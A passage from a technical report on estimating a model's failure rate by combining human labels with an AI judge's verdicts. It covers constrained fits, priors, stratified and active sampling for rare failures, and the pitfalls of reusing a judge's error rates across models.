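The gain is so large because the evaluator no longer has to learn the judge's error rates from 200 outputs. When the error rates are known, each verdict provides ρ² times as much information as a human label, so 10,000 verdicts are equivalent to about 4,000 labels, compared with only 131 when the error rates are unknown.

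### The cost of a wrong error rate

If the assumed rates are wrong, the estimate is biased. For small errors, the theorems give

bias ≈ −w × [θ × (error in TPR) + (1 − θ) × (error in FPR)] / J

where w = I_J / (I_H + I_J) is the judge's share of the information, 0.95 in the example. Suppose the evaluator assumes an FPR of 9% when it is really 8%. The bias is then −0.95 × 0.90 × 1 / 0.77, or about −1.1 points. The evaluator attributes too many of the flags to false alarms, so too few are left to count as failures.

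The same error in the TPR shifts the estimate by only 0.12 points. The FPR applies to the 90% of outputs that are acceptable and the TPR to the 10% that are failures, so an error in the FPR matters nine times as much. This ratio grows as failures become rarer, reaching 99 to 1 when the failure rate is 1%. Errors in the two rates can also cancel. If the FPR is one point too high and the TPR is nine points too low, the implied flag rate is still correct, so to this approximation the errors cause no bias.

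Fixing the rates lowers the MSE only if the squared bias is smaller than the reduction in variance:

bias² < 1.65² − 0.46² = 2.51, so the bias must be below 1.58 points

Dividing by 1.11 points of bias per point of FPR gives a break-even error of about 1.4 points. The break-even error for the TPR is roughly 13 points, although the approximation is less accurate for errors that large. The table gives the RMSE when one rate is wrong and the other is correct.

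| Error in the assumed rate | RMSE if the FPR is wrong | RMSE if the TPR is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 points | 0.46 points |
| 0.5 points | 0.72 points | 0.47 points |
| 1 point | 1.21 points | 0.48 points |
| 2 points | 2.27 points | 0.52 points |
| 5 points | 5.59 points | 0.77 points |

With an FPR error of 2 points, the constrained estimate is worse than the human labels alone, whose RMSE is 2.12.

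Estimating the FPR this accurately from paired labels on the same population would be too expensive. The estimate from the 200 outputs has a standard error of 2.0 points. Getting within 1.4 points with 95% confidence would take about 1,600 human labels, and with that many, the evaluator could estimate the failure rate without the judge, with a standard error of 0.75 points. Fixed values are therefore useful mainly when the evaluator has good evidence about the judge from another source.

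Larger samples also favour the unconstrained fit. If both samples grow by the same factor, the constraint's reduction in variance shrinks by that factor, but the bias from a wrong rate stays the same. With an FPR error of 1 point, the constraint's advantage disappears at about 400 human labels and 20,000 verdicts. It disappears at about 1,600 human labels with an error of half a point, and at about 100 with an error of 2 points.

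An experiment in the earlier version shows this problem on real data. Shen and colleagues had LLaMA-3.1-8B judge whether a smaller model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, had classified online comments correctly. The judge's FPR was 6.3%, but they centred the limits on 12.6%, its FPR on a different dataset. The constrained fit had a slightly higher MSE than the tuned estimator when the limits were tight, and a lower MSE when they were looser. Tighter limits reduce variance more but do more harm when they are centred on the wrong value.

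### Experiments with limits from the paired labels

Shen and colleagues tested the latest version on two kinds of task. In the first, a small target model, Qwen2.5-0.5B or LLaMA-3.2-1B, labelled comments from the Jigsaw dataset as toxic or not, and a wrong label counted as a failure. The judge, LLaMA-3.1-8B, caught about 94% of Qwen's errors and wrongly flagged 5% of its correct labels. The constrained fit lowered the MSE by about 9%.

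The second task used SafeRLHF, a set of responses that people had marked as safe or unsafe. The target was Alpaca-7B, and an unsafe response counted as a failure. Of the two judges, LLaMA-3.1-8B caught 82% of unsafe responses and flagged 3% of safe ones, while Qwen2.5-7B caught 98% but flagged 41% of safe ones. Here too the MSE fell by about 9%.

A 9% reduction in MSE has about the same effect as collecting 10% more human labels. It would lower the running example's RMSE from 1.65 to 1.57 points. This is far less than the improvement the theorems give for known error rates, because limits calculated from the paired labels add no new information. They can only help by making the fit more stable in small samples, where a few unusual outputs can distort the estimated error rates.

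A simulation by the same researchers is consistent with this. It used a failure rate of 50%, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, and 10,000 verdicts. The constrained fit had an RMSE of 5.8 points with 25 human labels, 4.3 with 50 and 3.1 with 100. The large-sample formula gives 6.0, 4.3 and 3.0 for the unconstrained fit, and the differences between the two fits are within the simulation's noise. Even with 100 human labels, the fitted FPR had a standard deviation of 3.7 points across samples, so the limits had not made the judge's error rates precise.

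The type of interval used for the limits had some effect when labels were scarce. On Jigsaw, Wald intervals gave slightly higher errors than more conservative intervals. If the judge happened to catch all 20 failures, a Wald interval would fix the judge's TPR at exactly 100% in the fit.

### Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence

A judge may be reliable on outputs it is sure about and poor on the rest, but a single TPR and FPR average over both. Shen and colleagues therefore also sort the outputs by the judge's confidence, divide them into equal groups and fit each group separately, with its own limits. The overall estimate is the average of the groups' failure rates, weighted by group size. This version lowered the MSE by about 23% on Jigsaw, equivalent to about 30% more human labels, and by over 30% on SafeRLHF, equivalent to at least 43% more.

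The limits do not fully explain this result. In the main experiments, people graded more outputs from the groups where the researchers expected the labels to vary most, which can improve precision even without the limits. When people instead graded each group in proportion to its size, the grouped method still had a clearly lower MSE on SafeRLHF, especially with few labels. On Jigsaw, its differences from the other strong methods were smaller.

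Using more groups leaves fewer human labels in each, so it does not always help. In a simulation where the failure rate differed between groups, two or three groups gave a lower MSE than one when labels were scarce. Three groups were not consistently better than two, and the differences narrowed as labels became plentiful.

### Comparisons with the simpler estimates

The researchers compared the constrained fit with the judge-only estimate on simulated data but not on the real datasets. In the simulations, the judge-only estimate generally had the higher MSE. The same would probably have been true on the real datasets for at least one judge, Qwen2.5-7B. It flagged 41% of safe responses, so its uncorrected rate would be far too high unless nearly all of the responses were unsafe.

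In another simulation, the constrained fit did much worse than either simple estimate. The failure rate was 1%, and the judge had a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%. With 25 human labels, the constrained fit had an RMSE of 12 points. The human-only estimate would have had an RMSE of 2.0 points, and the judge-only estimate about 1.0. With 100 human labels, the constrained fit's RMSE was still 7.7 points.

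The constrained estimates averaged about 2%, so most must have been close to the truth while a few were far off. With 25 labels, the whole error could be explained if 15 of the 1,000 simulated fits had ended near 100%. The cause is probably numerical, since the search takes steps of a fixed scale and the likelihood is very steep near zero. An evaluator could catch such a result by comparing it with the human-only estimate, and the simulation is a reason to check the published procedure's results when failures are rare.

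### A lower error is not a valid interval

Shen and colleagues measure bias, variance and MSE. They give no confidence interval for the failure rate and report no coverage, so their experiments support a claim about accuracy but not about interval width.

In the running example, with an assumed FPR one point too high, the constrained estimate has an RMSE of 1.21 points, better than the unconstrained fit's 1.65. But the estimate is 1.1 points too low on average, and the usual 95% interval, based on the standard error of 0.46, extends only 0.9 points on either side of it. So the interval would contain the true failure rate only about a third of the time.

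Taking the limits from the paired labels raises further problems. The theorems cover fixed error rates, not ranges, and an estimate that sometimes stops at a limit may not follow the normal distribution that the usual formula assumes. By design, each 75% interval also misses the true error rate in about a quarter of samples, so both intervals contain the true rates only about 56% of the time. Widening each interval to 97.5% would raise that to at least about 95%, but in the typical sample the resulting range for θ would run from about 3% to 20%, twice as wide as the human-only interval.

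Reliable outside limits on the judge's error rates can give an interval that is both valid and narrow. Suppose the evaluator fixes the FPR at 8% and the TPR at 85%, and can guarantee that the true FPR is within 1 percentage point of its fixed value and the true TPR within 5. The bias is then at most about 1.7 points. The bias-aware interval of Armstrong, Kolesár and Kwon allows for a bias of that size and extends 2.5 points either side of the estimate, compared with 3.2 for the tuned estimator.

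### Priors in place of limits

A hard limit rules out a TPR even slightly outside it, whereas a prior can express the same knowledge more gradually. Suppose earlier work suggests that the FPR is 8%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the TPR is 85%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Multiplying the six-count likelihood by these priors would lower the standard error in the example from 1.65 to about 1.1 points. The 1.1-point figure accounts for the stated uncertainty about the judge, but not for the possibility that the earlier work is misleading.

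Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, put their priors on different quantities. Their "chain rule estimate" uses the failure rates among flagged and passed outputs:

θ = Pr(H = 1 | A = 1) × q + Pr(H = 1 | A = 0) × (1 − q)

Hofer and colleagues give each of the three rates on the right a weak prior and update it with the data. They then draw 10,000 sets of values, calculate θ for each, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For the typical sample in the running example, the interval runs from about 7.2% to 13.7%, the same as the tuned estimator's interval on the log-odds scale. A weak prior adds almost no information, so the two intervals should agree. Hofer and colleagues say that being Bayesian does not in itself make their methods better.

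The approach does make it easy to design estimators for awkward cases, such as a judge that sometimes gives no usable verdict. The evaluator can treat "unknown" as a third verdict with its own failure rate. Hofer and colleagues tried this on ten question-answering systems, with 300 human-graded answers for each and about 3,300 more graded by Gemini Pro. This gave intervals 15% narrower than human labels alone, while the difference estimator's were 8% narrower. When they replaced the missing verdicts with a simple text-matching rule, the chain rule estimate's intervals were 19% narrower and the tuned estimator's were 21% narrower.

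Knowledge about the judge's error rates is harder to use in this form, because the share of flagged outputs that are failures depends on θ. With the example's judge, that share is 54% for a model that fails 10% of the time, but only 18% for a model that fails 2% of the time. A strong prior based on the first model would make the second model's failure rate look much higher than it is.

Hofer and colleagues also tested using the same labels to tune the method and to produce the estimate, which is the main worry about limits taken from paired labels. With 300 human labels, most of their tuned methods kept at least 95% coverage. But coverage fell to between 86% and 92% when they used the labels both to build a decision tree that grouped outputs and to choose the number of groups. Using labels twice is therefore not always harmful, but coverage has to be tested for each method.

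Cortinovis and Caron (2025), in *FAB-PPI*, object that Bayesian intervals like these do not guarantee coverage for every true value. They put a prior on the judge's average error, which the difference estimator subtracts. They then consider only intervals for that error that have the required coverage whatever its true size, and choose the one that would be shortest on average if the prior were right. A wrong prior can therefore make the interval wider but does not reduce its coverage, at least in samples large enough for the averages to be roughly normal.

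Their preferred prior is concentrated near zero but allows for occasional large errors. It shortens the interval when the judge's errors nearly cancel, but when the measured error is large, the method reverts to ordinary prediction-powered inference. The judge in the running example would probably gain little, since its bias of 5.7 points is almost three standard errors from zero. But an evaluator who is unsure what to assume about a judge risks less with this method than by assuming fixed error rates, because wrong rates bias the estimate itself.

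All of these methods treat the human label as the truth. *BayesJudge* (2026) drops that assumption for comparisons in which raters choose between two answers or call a tie. It gives each human rater a table of error probabilities and has each AI judge grade every pair in both orders. The model can then separate a preference for whichever answer comes first from a real difference in quality, because only the former pushes the two verdicts in opposite directions. Like Choi and colleagues' correction for human errors, it assumes that raters' labels on the same pair are related only through the underlying verdict.

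## Rare failures and the choice of which outputs people label

Most of the estimators described so far assume that people grade a random sample of outputs. When failures are rare, a random sample contains very few of them, and grading thousands of acceptable outputs adds little information.

Suppose a model fails once in a thousand outputs, so θ = 0.001, and its judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.01. This judge is better than the one in the running example (J is 0.89 instead of 0.77), but its uncorrected rate is much further off in relative terms:

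q = 0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 1.09%

That is about eleven times the true failure rate. Only 8.3% of the flagged outputs are failures, and the rest are false alarms.

Correcting the judge with random labels removes the bias but barely improves on the human labels alone:

ρ² = 0.89² × 0.000999 / (0.01089 × 0.98911) = 0.073

Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the tuned estimator is only as precise as a human-only estimate with about 8% more labels. The difference estimator would have ten times the variance of the human-only estimate, because it adjusts by the whole gap in flag rates, which comes almost entirely from false alarms. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 percentage points, a fifth of the failure rate, would require people to grade about 25,000 random outputs without the judge and about 23,100 with it.

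### Sampling flagged and passed outputs at different rates

The judge is much more useful if the evaluator lets its verdicts guide which outputs people grade. Suppose it has graded 100,000 outputs and flagged 1,089 of them. The evaluator draws one random sample from the flagged outputs and another from the passed ones, then weights each group's failure rate by the group's share of all outputs:

θ̂ = q × p̂_F + (1 − q) × p̂_P

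Here p̂_F and p̂_P are the shares of failures that people find in the flagged and passed samples. Survey statisticians call this stratified sampling. The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator divides the labels, provided that both groups get some, so the evaluator can choose the division that minimizes the variance. With so many verdicts, q is known almost exactly, and

Var(θ̂) = q² s_F²/n_F + (1 − q)² s_P²/n_P

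where n_F and n_P are the numbers of labels in the two groups, and s_F² = p_F(1 − p_F) and s_P² = p_P(1 − p_P) are the variances of a single label in each. At the best division, one more label reduces the variance by the same amount in either group:

q² s_F²/n_F² = (1 − q)² s_P²/n_P²

n_F / n_P = q s_F / [(1 − q) s_P]

This rule is called Neyman allocation. It gives a group more labels if the group is larger or its labels vary more. In the example, p_F is 8.3% and p_P is about 0.01%, so q × s_F is 0.0030 and (1 − q) × s_P is 0.0099. The flagged outputs therefore get 0.0030 / 0.0129, or 23% of the labels, although they make up only 1.1% of the outputs. The variance is then

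(0.0030 + 0.0099)² / n = 0.000168 / n

compared with 0.000999 / n for random labelling, a sixfold reduction. About 4,200 labels now give the precision that took 25,000. The table shows other divisions of 2,000 labels.

| Share of labels given to flagged outputs | Standard error | Random labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% (proportional) | 0.068 points | 2,160 |
| 5% | 0.038 points | 7,000 |
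| 10% | 0.032 points | 10,000 |
| 23% (Neyman) | 0.029 points | 11,900 |
| 50% | 0.033 points | 9,300 |
| 80% | 0.050 points | 4,000 |
| 90% | 0.071 points | 2,000 |

With proportional allocation, the gain is 8%, the same as the tuned estimator's. The rest of the sixfold gain comes from grading a larger share of the flagged outputs. The sixfold gain exceeds Dorner and colleagues' factor-of-two limit because that limit applies only when people grade a random sample.

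The method helps less when failures are common. In the running example, Neyman allocation gives 41% of the 200 labels to flagged outputs and lowers the standard error to about 1.35 points, from 1.65 with the tuned estimator.

### Why people must also grade passed outputs

With 2,000 labels, Neyman allocation assigns 463 to flagged outputs and 1,537 to passed ones. People would find about 38 failures among the flagged outputs and usually none among the passed ones, so labeling the passed group can seem unnecessary.

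An estimate from the flagged group alone would average 0.09% instead of the true 0.1%, because the judge catches 90% of failures. The evaluator could not know the size of this error. Every failure among the flagged outputs is one the judge caught, so grading them gives no information about the judge's TPR. If the judge missed half of all failures, the same procedure would average 0.05%, and the evaluator could not tell from the data that this was too low.

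Even 1,537 labels are too few to measure the judge's misses well. In 86% of samples, people would find no failures among the outputs the judge passed. The Wald formula breaks down in those samples, as it does in any sample without failures, so a nominal 95% interval covers the true rate only about 89% of the time. With the judge that misses half of all failures, coverage would be about 54%.

If people find one missed failure, the estimate rises from about 0.09% to 0.15%, because each graded output in the passed group represents about 64 of the 100,000 outputs, compared with 2.4 in the flagged group.

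If graders find no failures in 1,537 passed outputs, the failure rate among passed outputs could still be as high as about 0.19%, by the rule of three. Adding the 0.09% from the flagged group gives an upper limit of about 0.28%, even ignoring sampling error in that group. A random sample of 2,000 outputs with two failures would give an upper bound of 0.31%. The sixfold reduction in variance is therefore of little help to a team that needs to show that its failure rate is below some limit. Such a team should grade more passed outputs than Neyman allocation assigns.

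### Grouping outputs by the judge's score

Many judges give a probability or score as well as a verdict, so an evaluator can divide the outputs more finely. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, sort outputs into ten groups by score and apply the tuned correction within each group, with a separate weight λ for each. Their allocation rule gives each group labels in proportion to

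group's share of outputs × standard deviation of (H − λA)

The evaluator does not know this standard deviation before people grade any outputs, so Fisch and colleagues estimate it from the judge's confidence. An output to which the judge assigns a 50% chance of failure adds much more to the estimated standard deviation than one with a 1% chance. Shen and colleagues use a similar rule in the grouped version of constrained maximum likelihood.

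In a test of whether a model's summaries were supported by their source documents, 300 labels chosen this way gave an interval about as narrow as 600 random labels without a judge. On a question-answering dataset, the tuned estimator narrowed the human-only interval by up to about 20%, and the stratified version by up to about 30%. Fisch and colleagues prove that stratifying with proportional allocation never increases the tuned estimator's large-sample variance, though in their simulations it did not help when the groups were alike.

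Dividing labels poorly among groups can cancel the benefit of grouping. In their audits of GPT-5.5, Choi and colleagues grouped answers by the model's own confidence. With 200 labels, the RMSE was 4.56 points when every group got the same number of labels, whereas ignoring the groups would have given about 2.8. Proportional allocation gave 2.46 and the best possible allocation 2.41. Wrong answers were common, so even proportional samples contained plenty of them.

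In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the separate effects of grouping, correction and unequal allocation. They used three sets of human preferences between answers and 19 question-answering systems, and sampled a quarter of the human labels in each. On the preference data, the MSE of sampling without score groups was 1.07 to 1.62 times that of proportional sampling within ten groups.

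After that, correction lowered the MSE by only a further 1.0% to 5.3% across all the data, even with the best possible fixed weights. Scores within a narrow group are nearly the same, so a correction has little variation to use. With a yes-or-no judge it has none, because every output in a group has the same verdict.

Unequal allocation had much larger effects. When Liu and colleagues allocated labels by the judge's stated uncertainty, the MSE fell by 49.5% for one question-answering system and rose by 71.7% for another. In the second case, the judge rated the answers in the highest-scoring group as almost certain to be supported by evidence, but people found only 77% of them supported. The rule cut that group's labels from 25 to five, although people's labels for its answers still varied a lot. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme increased the MSE in 26 of 27 tests.

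They therefore recommend starting with proportional samples and a weighted average of the human labels. That is sound advice when failures are common, but in the rare-failure example it would lose nearly all of the gain. Overconfidence in the judge would also reduce the gain in that example. An evaluator who believed that the judge caught 99.9% of failures, when it really caught 90%, would give 76% of the labels to flagged outputs, and the variance would fall by a factor of 2.4 instead of six.

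An evaluator can instead learn the allocation from a pilot sample, but the pilot labels influence both which outputs people grade next and the final estimate. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the question-answering systems, a cautious version of this approach had a lower MSE than allocation by scores alone for 17 of 19 systems. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

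### A separate probability for each output

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, take the idea further by giving every output its own probability π of being graded by a person. Their estimate is the average, over all the outputs, of

A + (H − A)/π if a person grades the output, and A if not

Dividing by π keeps the estimate unbiased. An output with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times when it is selected, because it also represents similar outputs that people did not grade. The variance is lowest when π is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on similar outputs, √E[(H − A)²]. If the judge is wrong about an output with a very small π, the correction is very large, so Zrnic and Candès mix this rule with uniform sampling to keep every probability well above zero.

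They tested the method on a survey of Americans after the 2020 election, with a model predicting each person's answer from facts such as age and party. To estimate approval of Joe Biden's messaging with intervals of the same width, the method needed over 85% fewer answers than a random sample without predictions, but only about 25% fewer than a random sample combined with the difference estimator. The predictions therefore accounted for most of the reduction. In census data on age and income, the reductions were about 80% compared with the random sample alone and over 60% compared with the random sample plus the difference estimator.

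When failures are rare, the variance reduction depends on the form of the judge's output. With raw verdicts, the method counts every flag as a whole failure and then has to correct for the 92% that are false alarms. It would therefore give about half of the labels to flagged outputs and reduce the variance by a factor of only 2.4. Counting each flag as 0.083 of a failure, the fraction of flags that are real failures, restores the sixfold reduction.

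Choosing outputs this way can be worse than choosing them at random. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, returned to the election survey with a model that was trained on very little data and had poor uncertainty estimates. Active sampling then gave a smaller effective sample size than uniform sampling. They propose mixing the two rules in a way that keeps the variance low even if the estimates of the model's errors are somewhat wrong. In large samples, the best mixture is at least as precise as either rule alone, but the evaluator has to estimate the errors well enough to find it.

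Liu and colleagues tried a version of this remedy on their 19 question-answering systems. It beat uniform sampling within the same procedure for 18 of them, but beat simpler proportional sampling within score groups for only four.

### Choosing labels by the true answer

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* divides the labels by what people find, not by what the judge predicts. It uses error-rate inversion, which needs failures to estimate the TPR and acceptable outputs to estimate the FPR. With "failure" as the positive label, its rule for the shortest interval is approximately

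failures / acceptable outputs = [q / (1 − q)] × √[(1 − TPR) / FPR]

The evaluator first collects ten outputs of each kind to estimate the error rates, then applies the rule to the remaining labels. In the paper's simulations, this gave shorter intervals than an equal split.

However, a random sample may already be close to the best division. In the running example, the rule gives about 41 failures and 159 acceptable outputs, for a standard error of 2.66 points. An equal split gives 3.24, and a random sample with 20 failures gives 2.62. The rule is an approximation for very accurate judges, and here it sets the number of failures too high.

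Rare failures are a bigger difficulty because nobody knows which outputs are failures until people grade them. Choi and colleagues warn that finding enough failures and non-failures may require extra screening, which their efficiency calculations leave out. At a failure rate of 0.1%, people would have to grade about 10,000 random outputs to find the ten failures for the pilot. For 2,000 labels, the rule requires about 67 failures, which would take about 67,000 random labels to find. Searching only the flagged outputs would be quicker, but the judge has by definition caught every failure there, so its estimated TPR would be 100%.

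### Measuring harmful content on Pinterest

Social media companies face the same problem when they measure how often users see content that breaks their rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run every day for more than a year. The system estimates prevalence, the share of a day's views that went to content breaking a particular policy.

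Existing safety models give each item a risk score, and the system selects items with probability proportional to

number of views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant serves the same purpose as the labels for passed outputs in the example, since it gives even items with very low scores some chance of selection. The system weights each item by the inverse of its selection probability, so the scores affect the precision of the estimate but do not bias it. Compared with sampling by views alone, using the scores raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence confidential.

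In a simulation with a violation rate of 0.5%, using the risk scores to choose the sample made the intervals about 46% narrower. Squaring the scores narrowed the intervals by a further 15% or so, but raising the scores to the fourth power made the intervals 2.9 times as wide as using the scores unchanged. Extreme weighting fills most of the sample with risky-looking items and gives very large weights to a few violations with low risk scores. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores less accurate, the intervals widened by up to 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate.

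At Pinterest, a language model labels most of the sampled items, whereas people label them in the example. Human reviewers check the model before launch and on a random subsample afterwards. Using the model made labelling about 15 times faster and cut costs by more than 90%, but it brings back the judge's bias, which careful sampling cannot remove. If 0.1% of content breaks a policy and the model has an FPR of 0.1%, about half of the violations it reports are false alarms. Pinterest publishes the uncorrected rate by default. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the FPR reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the model's measured bias approaches the smallest change the team needs to detect.

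If people check items at random, measuring such a low FPR with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take about 100,000 acceptable items. People need to check far fewer items if they choose from those the labelling model flagged, because every false alarm is among them. If the model flags 0.19% of items and half of those flags are wrong, checking 500 flagged items would estimate the FPR with a standard error of about 0.004 points.

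## Corrections borrowed from another model or an earlier sample

A laboratory may evaluate many versions of a model while developing it. At five minutes per output, people would need about 83 hours to grade 200 outputs from each of five versions. Evaluators would therefore like to measure a judge's TPR and FPR once, on one model's outputs, and use those rates to correct the judge's verdicts on later models.

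### What has to stay the same

Reuse is valid if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the old outputs and the new ones:

TPR_new = TPR_old and FPR_new = FPR_old

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* defends this assumption by arguing that evaluators normally run the same judge with the same prompt on both samples. The assumption allows the failure rate to change, which is essential because the evaluator is trying to estimate the new rate.

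A fixed TPR and FPR are not enough for the difference estimator, because it subtracts the judge's average error, which also depends on the failure rate.

Suppose the 200 paired labels come from an early version that fails 30% of the time, and the judge then grades 10,000 outputs from the running example's model, which fails 10% of the time. The judge flags an average of 31.1% of the early version's outputs, only 1.1 points above the true rate, and 15.7% of the new model's outputs. The difference estimator gives 15.7 − 1.1 = 14.6%, while error-rate inversion gives (15.7 − 8) / 0.77 = 10%. The table shows each method's average estimate.

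| Method, using the early version's labels | Estimate for the new model (true rate 10%) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 30.0% |
| Tuned estimator | 18.6% |
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 15.7% |
| Difference estimator | 14.6% |
| Error-rate inversion | 10.0% |

In the paper's simulation, the judge had a J of 0.6, half of the new answers were correct, and the share of correct answers in the old sample varied from 25% to 75%. Inversion remained unbiased over 10,000 repetitions, but the difference estimator was biased whenever the two shares differed. The bias calculated from its formula is 10 percentage points when the old sample's share is 25% or 75%.

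When the assumption holds, old labels can replace many new ones. In the example, inversion with the early version's 200 labels has a standard error of about 2.8 points, the same as 116 new human labels would give. With 1,000 old labels, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, lower than the tuned estimator's with 200 new ones.

The assumption can fail even if the judge treats every kind of output as before. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* mentions length, style and the type of prompt as features that could affect verdicts. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable short answers and 20% of acceptable long ones. If a fifth of the old answers are long, its overall FPR is 8%. If three-fifths of the new answers are long, the FPR rises to 14%, and a model that fails 10% of the time would appear to fail 17%. The paper suggests measuring the error rates separately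 for short and long answers, which would correct the error in this example. Evaluators can do that only for features they have recorded, and each group needs enough labels.

### Why reuse forces a weight of 1/J

The tuned estimator usually avoids magnifying a weak judge's errors by giving the judge a small weight. Fiedler shows that this option disappears when the labels come from another model. The estimate is then

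old human rate + λ × (new flag rate − old flag rate)

If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the two flag rates differ on average by J(θ_new − θ_old). The estimate therefore averages

θ_old + λJ(θ_new − θ_old)

This equals θ_new for every pair of failure rates only when λ = 1/J, the weight that error-rate inversion uses. With fresh labels, the gap between the flag rates averages zero, so any weight gives θ_new on average. When the labels are borrowed, the gap averages J times the change the evaluator wants to measure, so the estimator has to divide it by J.

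The enlargement also applies to any difference in the judge's error rates between the two models. In this report's notation, Fiedler's formula for the resulting bias is

bias = [θ × (TPR_new − TPR_old) + (1 − θ) × (FPR_new − FPR_old)] / J_old

If the FPR is 2 points higher on the new model and the failure rate is 10%, the numerator of the bias is 1.8 points. The size of the bias then depends on how good the judge is.

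| J on the old model | Bias from a 2-point rise in FPR |
|---|---|
| 0.77 | 2.3 points |
| 0.5 | 3.6 points |
| 0.3 | 6.0 points |
| 0.1 | 18.0 points |

If the evaluator corrects two models' flag rates with the same error rates, the FPR cancels and the estimated difference between the models is the difference in their flag rates divided by J. For any judge better than chance, this makes the gap larger but never changes its direction. A shared correction therefore can't fix a wrong ranking, and it exaggerates the gap between the wrongly ranked models.

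Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose accuracy differed by 5 points. When J differed between the models by only 0.05, intervals from shared inversion had less than 95% coverage even at moderate J, and coverage worsened as J fell. In other simulations, J was 0.3 for one model and up to 0.6 for the other. At the largest mismatch, shared inversion was more biased and had lower coverage than the judge's raw verdicts. The tuned estimator, which used labels from both models, was much more stable. Inversion with separate labels for each model avoided most of the bias, but its estimates varied too much to be competitive.

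### Borrowed corrections on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler then tried the same methods on the MMLU-Pro answers of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key supplied the true labels.

A third of the questions were used to measure the judges' errors. The shared correction used labels only for Qwen's answers to these questions, as though Gemma 3 were a new model that nobody had graded. The tuned estimator used the same total number of labels, half from each model. The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

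| Subject and judge | True | Raw verdicts | Shared inversion | Tuned estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) |
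| Law, Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 (−7.1 to 37.4) | +1.1 (−7.7 to 10.3) |
| Law, Gemma 4 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 (−17.7 to 1.1) | +1.0 (−7.6 to 9.6) |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 (12.2 to 31.9) | +4.4 (−4.9 to 13.3) |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 (−4.6 to 10.8) | +5.5 (−3.9 to 14.8) |

In all eight comparisons, the shared correction gave an estimate further from the true difference than the raw verdicts did. Only two of its eight intervals contained the true difference.

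The biology result comes mostly from false alarms. Mistral Large wrongly flagged about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but only about 1% of Qwen's. A correction based on Qwen's answers therefore counted nearly all of Gemma 3's false alarms as real failures and magnified them by dividing by Qwen's J of 0.38. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 76.6%, but the corrected estimate was 24.4%. Dividing the raw gap of −12.7 points by 0.38 gives the −33 in the table.

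In mathematics the two models were practically tied, and each judge's error rates on their answers were much closer. The shared correction still favoured Qwen with both judges, and neither interval included zero. With Mistral Large, the FPR was 11.3% on Gemma 3's answers and 5.3% on Qwen's. Fiedler calculates that this mismatch accounts for about 5.4 points of the 7.3-point error in Gemma 3's estimated accuracy, and sampling error in the measured rates for the rest.

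In one case on the law questions, raw verdicts from Mistral Large gave both models an accuracy of about 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. The two errors happened to be nearly equal, so the raw difference between the models was almost exactly right. Applying shared inversion changed the estimated difference to 12.6 points, with an interval 44 points wide.

The tuned estimator did far better, but it also failed in biology. It ranked the two models correctly but overstated the difference by 9 to 10 points, and with Mistral Large the interval excluded the true difference. With twice as many labels, the estimates were 14.2 and 13.3 points, and the narrower intervals excluded the true difference for both judges. In the other three subjects, every tuned interval contained the true difference.

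Fiedler links the biology misses to the very poor quality of the judges. Chance may also have played a part. All the biology estimates relied on the same random third of the questions, so the misses are not independent failures of the method. If Gemma 3 happened to do unusually well on those questions, a judge with a J of 0.09 could do little to correct the estimate.

The study covers two small models and one benchmark. Its design may also have understated the judges' accuracy, since a judge would count as wrong for flagging faulty reasoning that led to a right answer. These limitations might affect the size of the errors, but they don't affect the arithmetic of shared corrections.

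### Checking J before borrowing a correction

Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model, with an interval, before trusting a corrected estimate. When models share a correction, the evaluator should also report the difference in J between them. A low J casts doubt on any estimate that relies on the judge, and a clearly nonzero difference is a reason not to share error rates between the models.

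These checks would have caught the biology failures. J was lower on Gemma 3's answers by 0.29 with Mistral Large (interval 0.13 to 0.46) and by 0.35 with Gemma 4 (0.19 to 0.51). In the other six comparisons, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still missed the true difference in four. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a correction.

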